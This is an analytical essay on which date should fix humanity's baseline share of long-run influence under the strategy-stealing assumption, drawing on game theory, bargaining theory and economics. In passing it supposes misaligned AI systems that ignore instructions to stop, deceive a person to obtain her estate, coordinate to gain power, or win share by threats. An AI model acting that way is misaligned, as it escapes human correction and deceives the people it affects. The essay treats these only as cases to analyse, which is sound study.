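# Choosing the reference date for humanity's baseline share of influence under strategy-stealing

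## The strategy-stealing assumption and the share it is meant to preserve

The strategy-stealing assumption is, loosely, the claim that humans competing with artificial intelligence (AI) for influence over the long-run future can keep whatever share they start with, if they have AI working on their behalf. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in 2019 in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starting with an example. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. One might hope that, in expectation, at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources go to things that humans like.

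A misaligned system is an AI that pursues goals its users and developers did not intend (Christiano's word is "unaligned"). An aligned one pursues what the people it works for want. In the example, anyone who expects humans to keep their 99 per cent needs a reason to think the AI will not outgrow them, because a holder of 1 per cent that grows a little faster than everybody else will eventually hold nearly everything.

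Christiano's reason is that the humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, there are a hundred equally placed parties, and by symmetry each should end up with a hundredth. This argument depends almost entirely on the groups being as effective as the AI, which the strategy-stealing assumption supplies. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The word "stealing" comes from game theory, where a player steals a strategy by playing it too. An aligned AI may not have to watch its rival to do this, if it can find the same plan by the same kind of search.

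Flexible influence is influence whose holder can decide later what to use it for. Money is a simple example, since an aligned AI can earn it just as a misaligned one would, but for a different owner. The assumption is limited to flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that cares only about paperclips can start turning steel into paperclips at once, and no human group would want to copy that. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned and undated exposition of the argument, explains that making paperclips uses up the AI's power without adding to it, so if the AI spends a 10 per cent share this way, humanity loses that 10 per cent and no more. Humans need to match only the strategies that gain power, and those are useful for almost any goal.

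### Shares and absolute wealth

Christiano frames the argument in terms of fractions because he thinks the long-run outcome depends, crudely, on how much weight different preferences carry and on which outcomes are physically possible. Human decisions barely affect what is possible, which depends mostly on distant stars. Colonising space faster would make somewhat more available, but astronomical events take millions of millennia and present decisions shift the timetable by decades. Apart from causing extinction, people can mainly change the relative weight of different preferences. On this view, the total available is nearly fixed, so a group's fraction of it determines how much the group gets.

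*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses an analogy to illustrate the difference between wealth and share of wealth. An investor with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a competing firm. The investor's remaining $50 doubles every year, while the competitor's $50 triples. After ten years the investor has $51,200, about a thousand times as much, and 1.7 per cent of the combined wealth. For most purposes the investor has done very well, but if the two are going to bid against each other for the same galaxies, the investor has all but lost. Humans could likewise become much richer in an economy full of AI while their share of influence over the long-run future fell to almost nothing.

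Someone who cares mainly about a comfortable life over the next century has little reason to mind this. The strategy-stealing argument is about people's preferences for the very long run.

### Taylor's unit-sum game

The division into 99 groups is an informal version of a theorem by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, whom Christiano credits with the argument. In her game, each of *n* players picks an action from the same list, and a rule gives each player a share of a prize. No share is negative and the shares add up to 1, so the game is called "unit-sum". The shares may depend on some fact about the environment, *x*, that nobody knows in advance.

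Such a game is symmetric if the players' identities make no difference, so that when players swap actions, they swap shares in the same way. A coalition is a set of players who act together. Its policy is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions, so members can randomise and coordinate their random choices.

Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to any coalition that contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number greater than 1. Given the other players' policies, such a coalition has a policy that brings it an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the value of *x*. Christiano's example is the case *k* = 100.

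The proof is short:

1. Treat everybody outside the majority as a single opposing coalition. It has at most *n*/*k* members.
2. The majority is then large enough to form *k* − 1 groups of exactly that size. A few players may be left over, and they can do anything.
3. Each group draws its actions from the same probability distribution that the opposing coalition uses, and does so independently of the other groups.
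4. There are now *k* groups of equal size with identical policies, namely the *k* − 1 copies and the original. Since identities make no difference, all *k* have the same expected share.
5. These *k* equal amounts cannot add up to more than 1, so none of them exceeds 1/*k*. The opposing coalition gets at most 1/*k*, and the majority gets the rest.

With a hundred players, one of them the AI, every human player has the same odds as the AI, so each of the hundred can expect a hundredth share. This is true however good the AI's policy is, because the other 99 players use the same one. The guarantee holds only in expectation, though, and an unlucky draw can leave the humans with less.

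The proof depends on two demanding conditions. One is symmetry, which means that a human group that does what the AI does must get what the AI gets. In practice, though, the right way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. Taylor suggests reading an "action" as a way of turning those circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but she concedes that it is not obvious how to extract this from another agent's behaviour so that somebody else can use it.

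The other condition is knowledge of the opposing side's policy, without which there is nothing to draw from in step 3. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two ways humans could fall short in practice. They might be unable to conceptualise what the AI is doing, much as a hedge fund cannot copy a rival that hides its methods. Or they might understand the strategy but be unable to carry it out, like a fund that knows its rival has trained a machine-learning model on market data but has no staff who could do the same. Enough detail about the strategy can make up for a lack of skill, since a fund with the rival's source code and data could run the same process without good engineers.

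The majority's groups act independently of each other, and each needs to coordinate only as well as the minority does. Humans may not manage even this. Christiano considers a world in which misaligned AIs, whose values may be easier to state precisely, coordinate very efficiently in using their 1 per cent, while humans cannot form 99 coalitions that work as well.

### An approximation with known failures

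At the end of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano writes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that one can basically act as if it were true and then study the ways it might fail, of which he lists eleven.

Christiano ranks misalignment as the most important way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. If people can build smart AI but cannot align it, then building a very smart AI is a good strategy for whoever happens to share its goals and is of no use to anyone else. Differences in saving also matter. Suppose an AI has 1 unit of resources and humans have 99. If the AI devotes everything it has to influencing the long-run future and humans devote a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of the outcome is a little over 9 per cent (Christiano rounds it to 10). He regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might recover, for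 example by taxing savers.

Bargaining by threat breaks the unit-sum condition. Suppose 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the 1 per cent threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. The majority cannot copy this strategy. In Taylor's game the prize always adds up to 1, so no player can threaten to destroy it. Christiano is unsure how serious the problem is but says he could imagine it being "a big deal".

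Value drift between generations matters for any comparison with the distant past. Christiano calls it the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them, since later generations came to want other things. Christiano worries about this less than about AI, partly because he is inclined to let later generations have their turn as earlier ones did. The rest of his list covers institutions with their own agendas, the human need to stay alive, human susceptibility to manipulation, values that are easier to persuade people of than others, recklessness, the coordination problem already described, and some odd possibilities involving simulated civilisations.

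A reader could reasonably conclude from this list that the assumption is mostly false. But Christiano points out that a large human majority would not have to rely on copying, since it could stop a minority from doing harm. The approximation may therefore err in either direction. Who is right matters little for the choice of a starting date, because even someone who thinks humans will lose ground because the assumption fails needs to know what share they started with.

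### Where the count begins

The argument has a gap here. In the opening example, the AI already has its 1 per cent, with no account of how it got that share or whether anyone should count it as a loss to humanity. Taylor's theorem also takes the number of players on each side as an input, and its guarantee covers what happens from there on.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* begins a step earlier, when humanity has all the power. Humanity then makes a mistake that costs it, say, 10 per cent of that power. It might delegate some high-level decisions to an AI system that turns out to be working towards a different goal and does not stop when people tell it to, much as an investor might put money into a Ponzi scheme and be unable to get it back. Strategy-stealing starts only after this loss. Humanity divides into nine chunks of 10 per cent each, every chunk copies the AI, and humanity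 keeps 90 per cent in the limit.

The same text gives humanity two different starting shares. Near the top, humanity "started out with 100% of the power", but in the passage on copying, it "started out with 90% power". The figures differ because they serve different purposes. The larger is the starting point for asking how AI systems could ever come to hold all the power, and the smaller is the input to the symmetry argument. But they give opposite answers to whether humanity kept its share. Humanity lost nothing if the baseline is 90 per cent, but if the baseline is 100 per cent, it permanently lost a tenth before any strategy-stealing began.

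Taylor mentions another moment in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, an essay that preceded her theorem. Unless some disaster prevents everyone from colonising space, she expects the percentage of the universe's resources that humans can reach to be roughly the percentage of power they hold "at the time of space colonization". This date marks the end of the contest, when a share of power becomes a share of resources, but it doesn't determine which earlier share to compare that one with.

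Humanity's share of influence at time *t*, written *h*(*t*), is the fraction of all influence over the long-run future that humans hold at that time. The baseline share is *h*(*T*), humanity's share at the reference date *T*. Humanity has lost influence by a later time *t* if *h*(*t*) is smaller than *h*(*T*).

Writing the share as one number is itself a simplification. In her earlier essay, Taylor imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and that people disagree irreconcilably about which. Some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy panels that absorb blue, so how much power a person ends up with depends on the colour. She suggests that an undecided user's AI match the overall mix of panels. If 60 per cent of all the panels people buy absorb green, the AI should put 60 per cent of the user's panel budget into green ones. The user then produces the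 same percentage of the energy whichever colour the sun turns. One number is enough when holdings are balanced like this, but otherwise *h*(*t*) is at best an average over possible futures.

There are three main candidates for the reference date. The baseline can be fixed at a date before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It can instead be fixed at the moment when people deploy powerful AI. Some influence may already have changed hands by then, and shares may crystallise afterwards, meaning they stop drifting. Or the baseline can roll, so that the share at each step is compared only with the share at the previous step.

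### The species share and its distribution

All three candidates concern humanity's total share of influence, which can stay the same even if its distribution among people changes completely. Christiano suggests a lottery as one remedy for poor coordination among humans. Groups that find it hard to work together could stake their influence and let the winner act for itself. Suppose all 99 human groups in his example did so on equal terms. Each group's expected share before the draw would still be one hundredth, but afterwards one group would hold 99 per cent of all influence and the other 98 would hold none. Humanity's total share would be unchanged, so the outcome would meet the standard of the strategy-stealing argument.

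The majority's guarantee also does not extend to its individual members. As long as every human group copies the AI faithfully, each can expect a hundredth of the total, but Taylor's theorem does not protect any single group against the other 98 if they play differently. Christiano notes that a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but not the reverse. A country, a social class or an individual is a minority relative to the rest of humanity, so humanity as a whole could keep its share even if most humans lost theirs.

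The distinction also affects what counts as a loss when influence passes to AI developers, meaning the companies that build frontier AI and the people who own and run them. If their systems are aligned with them, *h*(*t*) does not change, however few people hold that share, because the owners are human. If the systems are misaligned and the owners have not noticed, *h*(*t*) has already fallen.

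## When the choice of date changes the verdict

Suppose that the strategy-stealing assumption held exactly, and at every moment. Whatever share of influence humans had at a time *s*, their expected share at any later time *t* would be the same:

E[*h*(*t*) | everything up to *s*] = *h*(*s*)

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The usual example is the bankroll of a gambler who makes only fair bets. The gambler may win or lose, but the best forecast of the future bankroll is always its current amount.

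In that case the reference date makes no difference to what anyone should expect. An observer at the earliest date expects humans to have the same share at deployment as they have now, and the same share again at the end. The expected shortfall, *h*(*T*) minus the final share, is therefore zero for every choice of *T*. (Taylor's theorem only sets a floor. If a large majority can do better than copying its rivals, as Christiano thinks it might, humanity's expected share rises over time and later baselines are on average more demanding.)

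So the date can matter only if humans have good or bad luck between the two dates, or if strategy-stealing fails between them. Failure includes cases in which people have a good strategy and do not use it.

### Retention from one date to the next

Take a series of dates *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, and let *r*ᵢ be the fraction of its share that humanity retains in the period ending at *t*ᵢ, so that *r*ᵢ = *h*(*t*ᵢ)/*h*(*t*ᵢ₋₁). Then

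*h*(*t*ₙ) = *h*(*t*₀) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

This is true by definition, whatever caused the changes. Measuring the baseline at *t*₁ instead of *t*₀ means comparing the final share with *h*(*t*₀) × *r*₁, so *r*₁ cancels out. A later date therefore excludes every loss that came before it. It also excludes earlier gains, since if humans had regained some of their share by the later date, their final share would be compared with a higher baseline.

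The following example is invented, and later sections use it again. The figures are percentages of all influence over the long-run future.

| Date | All humans | AI developers (part of the human total) | Misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Deployment of powerful AI | 95 | 20 | 5 |
| Crystallisation | 80 | 40 | 20 |

Nothing changes after the third date. Humanity retains 95 per cent of its share in the first period and about 84 per cent (80/95) in the second, so it retains 80 per cent overall. The developers' growth from 1 to 40 does not affect this result, because they are human, although everybody else's share falls from 99 to 40.

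The final shortfall is 20 points against a baseline from before transformative AI and 15 points against one from deployment. A rolling baseline shows a fall of 5 points and then one of 15 as they happen, but once shares have crystallised, the comparison is between 80 and 80, so there is no shortfall.

Humanity lost influence measured against either of the first two baselines, though the size of the loss differs. In general, two dates give opposite verdicts on whether humanity lost influence only if the final share is below the baseline at one date but not at the other. In the example, that happens only if one of the dates is at or after crystallisation.

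The date matters less to someone who worries only about losing nearly everything. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* takes this view, saying that if humanity gave up half of its power by mistake and kept the rest, the future would be half as good, but this would not be an existential catastrophe. The investor who gave half of $100 to a faster-growing competitor fares far worse, because the investor's share of the combined wealth shrinks towards zero. After ten years it is 1.7 per cent, which is 1.7 per cent of the investor's share before the gift and 3.4 per cent of the share just after it. By either baseline, the investor has lost nearly everything. Only a baseline set very late, when the investor's share was already tiny, would make the outcome look acceptable.

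### Bad luck

In the invented example, luck could explain the loss in the second period but not in the first. Before transformative AI, misaligned systems have no influence. If strategy-stealing held exactly, their expected share at deployment would also be zero, and since a share cannot be negative, their actual share would be certain to be zero. Bad luck in fair contests therefore cannot explain their first 5 points. People must have handed these over by mistake, or lost them in some other way that the assumption rules out.

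The loss of the next 15 points could be bad luck. Suppose a contest after deployment has a three-in-four chance of leaving humans with everything and a one-in-four chance of leaving them with 80 per cent, as in the example. Their expected share is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95 per cent, exactly what they started with.

Luck alone is unlikely to produce large gains in share. A party that starts with 5 per cent and takes part only in fair contests has at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 20 per cent. If its chance were higher, it could raise its expected share above 5 per cent by stopping when it reached 20, which is impossible if every contest is fair. By the same reasoning, it has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 50 per cent and a one in twenty chance of taking everything. An observer who sees misaligned systems go from 5 per cent to 50 therefore has good reason to suspect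 that strategy-stealing has failed, although a single history cannot prove it.

Losses through bad luck are still losses of influence. Suppose the hundred equally placed parties in Christiano's example enter a winner-takes-all contest. There is a 99 per cent chance that a human group wins, so humanity's expected share equals its starting share and the strategy-stealing assumption holds perfectly. If the AI wins all the same, humans have no influence over the long-run future, and it seems perverse to say that they kept their share because the odds were fair. But the bad draw does not show that they chose a worse strategy than the AI did. The comparison of *h*(*t*) with *h*(*T*) should therefore include the effects of luck, while a test of the assumption has to allow for them.

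One could object that humans had no complaint before the draw, so they have none afterwards, but how persuasive this is depends on one's attitude to risk. Christiano's argument concerns expected shares, which suits someone who values the last galaxy as much as the first. Someone who would rather have half the universe for certain than a 60 per cent chance of all of it will see exposure to the contest as bad in itself, so even perfect strategy-stealing will not be enough for them.

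The losing humans end up 99 points short of a baseline measured before the draw, but not short of one measured afterwards, because they already had nothing by then.

### What each starting share guarantees

If strategy-stealing is only approximately true, we can ask what a given starting share guarantees in the worst case. For symmetric contests over a fixed prize, Taylor's theorem gives this guarantee as a step function of the starting share. For a human share *h* below 1, the guaranteed expected share is 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the largest whole number that does not exceed 1/(1 − *h*).

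The steps come from the proof, in which the majority forms groups as large as the opposing side and has each group copy it. Members who do not fit into a group may get nothing:

- With 95 per cent, humans can form nineteen groups of 5, with nobody left over. The guarantee is 95 per cent.
- With 74 per cent, they can form two groups of 26 and have 22 left over. The guarantee is two thirds.
- With 60 per cent, they can form one group of 40 and have 20 left over. The guarantee is half.
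- With less than 50 per cent, they cannot form even one group, and there is no guarantee.

A loss before the reference date can therefore change the guarantee by much more or much less than the size of the loss. If humans fall from 74 per cent of influence to 67, their guaranteed share stays at two thirds. A further fall to 66 per cent lowers it to half. In the invented example, the shares of 95 and 80 per cent both happen to sit exactly on a step, so the guaranteed share equals the share of influence in each case.

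In some games, no strategy lets a majority secure its full proportion, so the steps are not just an artefact of the proof. One example is a game with five players, who each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour pays 1, and those who picked the rarer colour split the money equally. The game is zero-sum, meaning that gains and losses cancel out, and it treats all the players alike.

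Suppose two of the players form a team, with one picking red and the other blue. The other three form a majority and can even see the pair's choices before making their own. If all three pick blue, the four blue players pay 1 each and the lone red player collects 4, so the pair gains 3 and the majority loses 3. If two of the three pick blue and one picks red, the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players get 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the majority loses 0.5. The same holds with the colours swapped, so the majority loses whatever it picks.

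Adding 1 to each player's result and dividing by 5 turns this into a contest over a fixed prize of 1. The three-player majority's best result is then (3 − 0.5)/5, or half the prize. This is exactly the share the theorem guarantees them, although they make up 60 per cent of the players.

A larger version does the same for other shares. If the minority has *m* members and there are *m* colours, with one minority member on each, the minority's share of the prize is 1 divided by the number of players on the least popular colour. With 26 opponents and 74 humans, 100 players are spread over 26 colours, so at least one colour has three players or fewer and the opponents get at least a third of the prize. No improvement in the proof could therefore raise the guarantee for 74 per cent above two thirds.

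This is a rather contrived worst case, since the rules make surplus members of the majority a liability. In many contests the surplus members would do about as well as anyone else, so 74 per cent of the players would get about 74 per cent of the prize. The theorem does not establish which kind of contest AI will bring about.

Taylor also gives an example of why a share below half carries no guarantee. Each player names one of *k* options, and those who named the most popular option split the prize. A majority can secretly pick an option at random and have all its members name it. An outsider has only a 1/*k* chance of guessing it, so with a long enough list of options the majority takes nearly everything. Humans in the minority would lose this way only if the other side acted as one body and kept its choice secret. Taylor thinks small coalitions can spy on large ones more easily than the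 reverse, so a human minority might do better in practice.

### Dividing the future by agreement

In Taylor's contests the players always share out the whole prize. If fighting would destroy some of it, both sides have a reason to negotiate, and the starting point then matters in a different way. Bargaining theorists describe a negotiation by the set of payoffs the parties could reach together and by a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). A bargaining rule picks one outcome from the set. John Nash's rule, from 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The egalitarian rule gives every party the largest equal gain possible. Proportional rules generalise this by keeping the gains in some fixed ratio, such as two to one.

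The disagreement point is a kind of baseline, and parties who bargain in stages can reset it by settling a small question first and then treating that settlement as the fallback for a larger one. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules for which such a reset makes no difference. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, gives the exact condition. If two problems have the same disagreement point, and every option in the smaller one is also available in the larger, then solving the larger problem directly must give the same outcome as solving the smaller one first and using its solution as the disagreement point for the larger.

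Kalai used this condition and others to single out the proportional rules. The others are necessary because, as Rachmilevitch points out, a rule under which talks always fail would also satisfy this one. A later paper, *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, shows that a weaker form of the condition is enough if the outcome varies continuously with the set of options.

The egalitarian rule passes because equal gains move the parties along a straight line from the disagreement point, and stopping partway does not change that line. Under Nash's rule, the ratio of the gains depends on the rate at which the parties can trade one payoff for the other, and that rate may differ between an early stage and a late one.

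In two of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In the first, the Union gets 1 − *t* and the candidate gets *t*. In the second, the candidate gets √*t* instead. Kıbrıs treats these as separate cases, but every pair of payoffs in the first is also available in the second, so they can serve as two stages of one negotiation.

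| Rule | Second problem solved directly (Union, candidate) | First problem, then the second from there |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.50, then 0.62, 0.62 |
| Nash | 0.67, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.50, then 0.63, 0.61 |

Under Nash's rule, the intermediate agreement costs the Union about 0.04 and brings the candidate about 0.03.

The parties may therefore disagree over how often to reset. Hu and Rocheteau (2020), in *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, analysed a buyer with limited means who bargains with a seller over a divisible good. They bargain in rounds, and each agreement stands in later rounds. When the risk of a breakdown between offers is very small, a single round leads to Nash's outcome (weighted by bargaining power), and infinitely many tiny rounds lead to Kalai's. The outcomes differ only if the buyer's limit on payment binds. Given the choice, the buyer would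 choose one round, while the seller would choose infinitely many to delay the point at which the limit binds.

Continuous resetting does at least give a definite result. In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) used each agreement as the disagreement point for the next and made the steps ever smaller. With Nash's rule at every step, the agreements converge to a single path, and several other rules give the same path. It depends on the order in which new options become available, not on how quickly they appear.

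If humans and AI systems divide the future by bargaining, a proportional rule would let them use each interim agreement as a new baseline without changing the final division. This could be useful while nobody knows how much of the universe is within reach. Rachmilevitch shows that under such a rule, parties who do not know whether further options will open up can always sign an interim deal that improves everyone's fallback without changing the eventual outcome. Under Nash's rule, an interim agreement may change the outcome, so each side has reason to care when the next one is signed.

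But Kalai's result covers only resets to a point that the parties have agreed on under the same rule. Earlier thefts, mistakes or strokes of luck can still affect the outcome. Suppose, in a variant of the invented example, that failing to agree would destroy a tenth of what each side holds. If they negotiate at deployment, the fallbacks are 85.5 for humans and 4.5 for misaligned systems, and an agreement prevents a loss of 10 points. Dividing those points equally gives humans 90.5. If they negotiate only when the shares have reached 80 and 20, the fallbacks are 72 and 18, and humans get 77. Nash's rule gives the same figures, because each point one side gives up goes to the other. Under either rule, the delay leaves humans 13.5 points worse off.

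A proportional rule also requires the parties to compare their gains. Another of Kıbrıs's examples doubles the Union's payoffs, which could be only a change of units. Nash's rule still sets the tariff at one half, but the egalitarian rule moves it to two thirds. Humans and a misaligned system may have no common unit for how much each values an outcome. They could count shares of resources instead, but they would still need a ratio for dividing the gains. If the ratio follows the shares of influence they already hold, an agreement at deployment gives humans 85.5 plus 95 per cent of the 10 points saved, or 95, and the later agreement gives them 72 plus 8, or 80. Each agreement gives the parties the same shares they held when they made it, so they would still have to settle which date's shares to use.

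## A baseline fixed before transformative AI

The earliest candidate for the reference date is a time when no AI held influence of its own. An AI holds influence of its own if what happens to some resource depends on the AI's goals and not on any human's. A program that faithfully does what its owner wants adds to the owner's influence and has none itself. Every holder of influence at the reference date was therefore human, so *h*(*T*) is 100 per cent.

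The shortfall at a later time *t* is 100 per cent minus *h*(*t*), which is the share that AI systems hold at *t*. By this measure, humanity has lost influence as soon as any AI system has some. In the invented example, the loss is 5 percentage points at deployment and 20 at crystallisation.

The case for this baseline has four premises:

1. The comparison should include every loss of human influence to AI.
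2. Humans cannot lose influence to AI before an AI holds some, so a baseline from before that time leaves no loss out.
3. The baseline should be out of reach of anyone who would profit from changing it, and nobody can change what people held at a date already past.
4. Humans were entitled to what they held at that date, so a shortfall gives them grounds for complaint.

The claim that this baseline captures every loss is hard to dispute, although it counts only net losses. If humans lose 10 points to AI systems and regain them before crystallisation, the final comparison shows no loss. The claims about gaming and entitlement are more doubtful, and a prior question is whether anyone can say when the reference date was.

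### Looking for the date

Choosing a date would be easy if machine intelligence arrived on a particular day. The simplest model in the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* has such a threshold. Computers get steadily cheaper, and at a certain price machines that can replace human workers become as good an investment as ordinary computers, so people start to build them in large numbers. Hanson considers this suddenness unrealistic and makes the transition gradual in later versions of the model.

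In the more realistic version, job types form a continuum, ordered by how large an advantage humans have over computers. Computers do the jobs below a certain border, and humans do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up. The technology improves gradually, so there is "no special date" on which anyone invents machine intelligence.

The border can still move quickly. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year. Machines then go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Hanson's equations also imply that human wages fall by a quarter over those years if interest rates stay constant. The wage equals the human advantage at the border, which triples, times the income from a computer, which falls to a quarter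 of its starting level.

One could instead try to date the change by its effect on growth, since transformative AI is defined by its very large economic effects. With Hanson's cautious figures, annual growth is 4.3 per cent without machine intelligence and 45 per cent with it. But the timing of the jump depends heavily on how technology improves. Suppose automation lowers the weight of human labour in production from 25 per cent to 24.1. If technology improves at a steady rate regardless of output, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 14. If technology improves with accumulated experience of production, the doubling time falls to 13 months.

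The exact date hardly matters for humanity's total share, which was 100 per cent in 1800, 1950 and 1990. Anyone worried about the blurred period can pick a date well before it and get the same baseline.

Hanson's border also tracks who does the work rather than who has influence. In his model, machine workers may be owned, or they may be autonomous and repay the cost of their creation from their wages. If humans owned all the machines and the machines did as their owners wished, machines could do every job while *h*(*t*) stayed at 100 per cent. Human incomes in this economy could even rise rapidly if humans kept a constant fraction of all capital, although wages might fall below what a human needs to live.

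Humanity's share may never have been 100 per cent. Christiano's list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail includes institutions with their own agendas. If a bureaucracy pursues an end that none of its members wants, no human holds the influence it uses. Humanity's share in 1950 was therefore 100 per cent only if institutions count as human holders. Stipulating that they do seems reasonable, but a defender of AI systems might ask why a company run entirely by software should not count as well.

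### What a past date protects

Nobody can now change how much influence people held in 1990, so a baseline fixed at that date is safe from manipulation. This matters little for humanity's total share, which is 100 per cent however influence was divided among people. The comparison also needs a later figure, *h*(*t*), which can be manipulated because it depends on who counts as human.

Hanson's machine workers might include uploads, which are computer simulations of the neural connections in a particular person's brain. Suppose that at crystallisation biological humans hold 10 per cent of influence and uploads hold the other 90. Humanity has then lost nothing if uploads count as human, but nine tenths of the future if they don't. Many cases fall between a faithful upload and an AI that merely imitates somebody, such as an upload that its owner has edited to be more obedient. Anyone with an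 interest in the verdict could argue about where to draw the line, and a baseline from 1990 would not settle the argument.

A past date would be more useful for dividing influence among people, because individual shares change from year to year. In the invented example, AI developers hold 1 per cent before transformative AI and 20 per cent at deployment. If people will keep whatever share they hold at some future date, they have a reason to grab as much as possible before then. A past date removes this incentive, but it leaves open which past date to use, and people who grew rich between 2010 and 2020 would have good reason to prefer 2020.

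### From humanity's share to individual holdings

The 100 per cent belongs to humanity as a whole, so a baseline that fixes this total does not fix how it is divided among people. Fixing the distribution too would be a much stronger demand, because it would mean recording each person's share before transformative AI and treating any later fall in it as a loss.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the forecasting group published in July 2026, describes a world in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and put it off until 2040. The group offers this plan as a recommendation, though it regards the effects that follow from the plan as predictions. After superintelligence arrives, people divide up the resources of space. The authors left this part out of the main text, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), because they worried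 that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. It appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance instead. (Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed some of the scenario's text.)

Everyone begins with a ticket to part of the reachable universe. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum, puts the expected size of each ticket at a ten-billionth of the whole. People may sell their tickets, and those who were rich before AI can afford to buy more of them. Wealth from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, thus turns into lasting claims on space.

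How much of the universe the rich could buy depends on the price of the tickets. Suppose, for illustration, that the richest 1 per cent of people own 40 per cent of everything on Earth. If all the tickets together are worth ten times as much as all the assets on Earth, the richest 1 per cent could buy only 4 per cent of the universe with everything they have. If the tickets are worth 40 per cent as much as those assets, they could buy all of it. The commenter expects something closer to the first case, because giving everyone a ticket creates so much new wealth that there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even if most people care little about their galaxies.

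A critic of the epilogue takes the danger more seriously in a published response. The energy available to a person grows roughly in proportion to the number of galaxies they own, and that energy ultimately limits how long they can live. Someone with a thousand galaxies could therefore live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived. The epilogue's defence is that even the poorest people would be very rich by the standards of 2026. The critic accepts this but objects that the inequality would still be permanent. The critic also thinks the prospect of permanent inequality would make people reckless now, by encouraging them to take bad bets and oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains.

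The authors have not answered this criticism in the Alignment Forum discussion, but one reply there is relevant. A commenter asked how anyone would define torture and slavery precisely enough to ban them. One author replied that AIs might be competent enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, and that the epilogue only sketches what the solutions might look like. If that also applies to the sale of galaxies, the treatment of old wealth is provisional. Another commenter worried that equal tickets would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. The response was that live-and-let-live has worked better than most other deals, which supports handing out tickets widely but not letting the rich buy them up.

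Humanity's total share is the same however people divide the galaxies among themselves. Anyone who thinks concentrated ownership is worse therefore needs a standard for individual shares. The distribution of wealth before AI is an odd standard for them to choose, because they object to that distribution persisting.

Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that an AI that really cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the arbitrary distribution of wealth at the moment of the singularity. One reply is that such an AI would be very hard to build, and that companies are more likely to build AI that follows their own specifications. This is a reason to expect holdings from before the singularity to survive. Political philosophers have written a good deal on the separate question of whether they should.

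### Whether old holdings still bind

Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known defence of the view that history determines who should own what. It has three parts:

- **Acquisition:** how a person may come to own something that nobody owns.
- **Transfer:** how ownership may pass from one person to another, as by gift or sale but not by theft or fraud.
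- **Rectification:** what to do when people have broken the rules of acquisition or transfer.

A distribution, however unequal, is just if everyone is entitled under these rules to what they hold. In Nozick's example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick argues that if the distribution was just beforehand, it is just afterwards, because everyone chose to pay.

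On this theory, no date has special standing. People's holdings from before AI are just only if they acquired them justly, and much of the world's land and wealth changed hands through conquest, slavery and fraud. Nozick accepted that past injustices might be great enough to temporarily require a more extensive state than he otherwise thought legitimate. Using the 2020 distribution as the baseline would preserve the results of those injustices. A baseline for humanity's total share avoids this problem, because the wrongs were between humans.

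A baseline fixed before transformative AI has its own problem, which is that nobody owned any galaxies in 2020. Nozick asks whether a private astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the entire uninhabited universe. People who have never left Earth have an even weaker claim. Before AI, humans had the prospect that whoever eventually took the galaxies would be human, but being the only contender for something does not mean owning it. They could still object to an AI that gained its share by deceit or force, but their complaint would be about its methods.

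Willing transfers are harder to fit into a pre-AI baseline. Suppose a woman leaves her estate to an AI with goals of its own, knowing what those goals are. Humanity's share falls, which counts as a loss against the baseline. But under Nozick's theory, nobody has grounds for complaint, provided the theory allows an AI to own things at all. If the AI had lied to her about its goals, the transfer would be fraudulent and require rectification.

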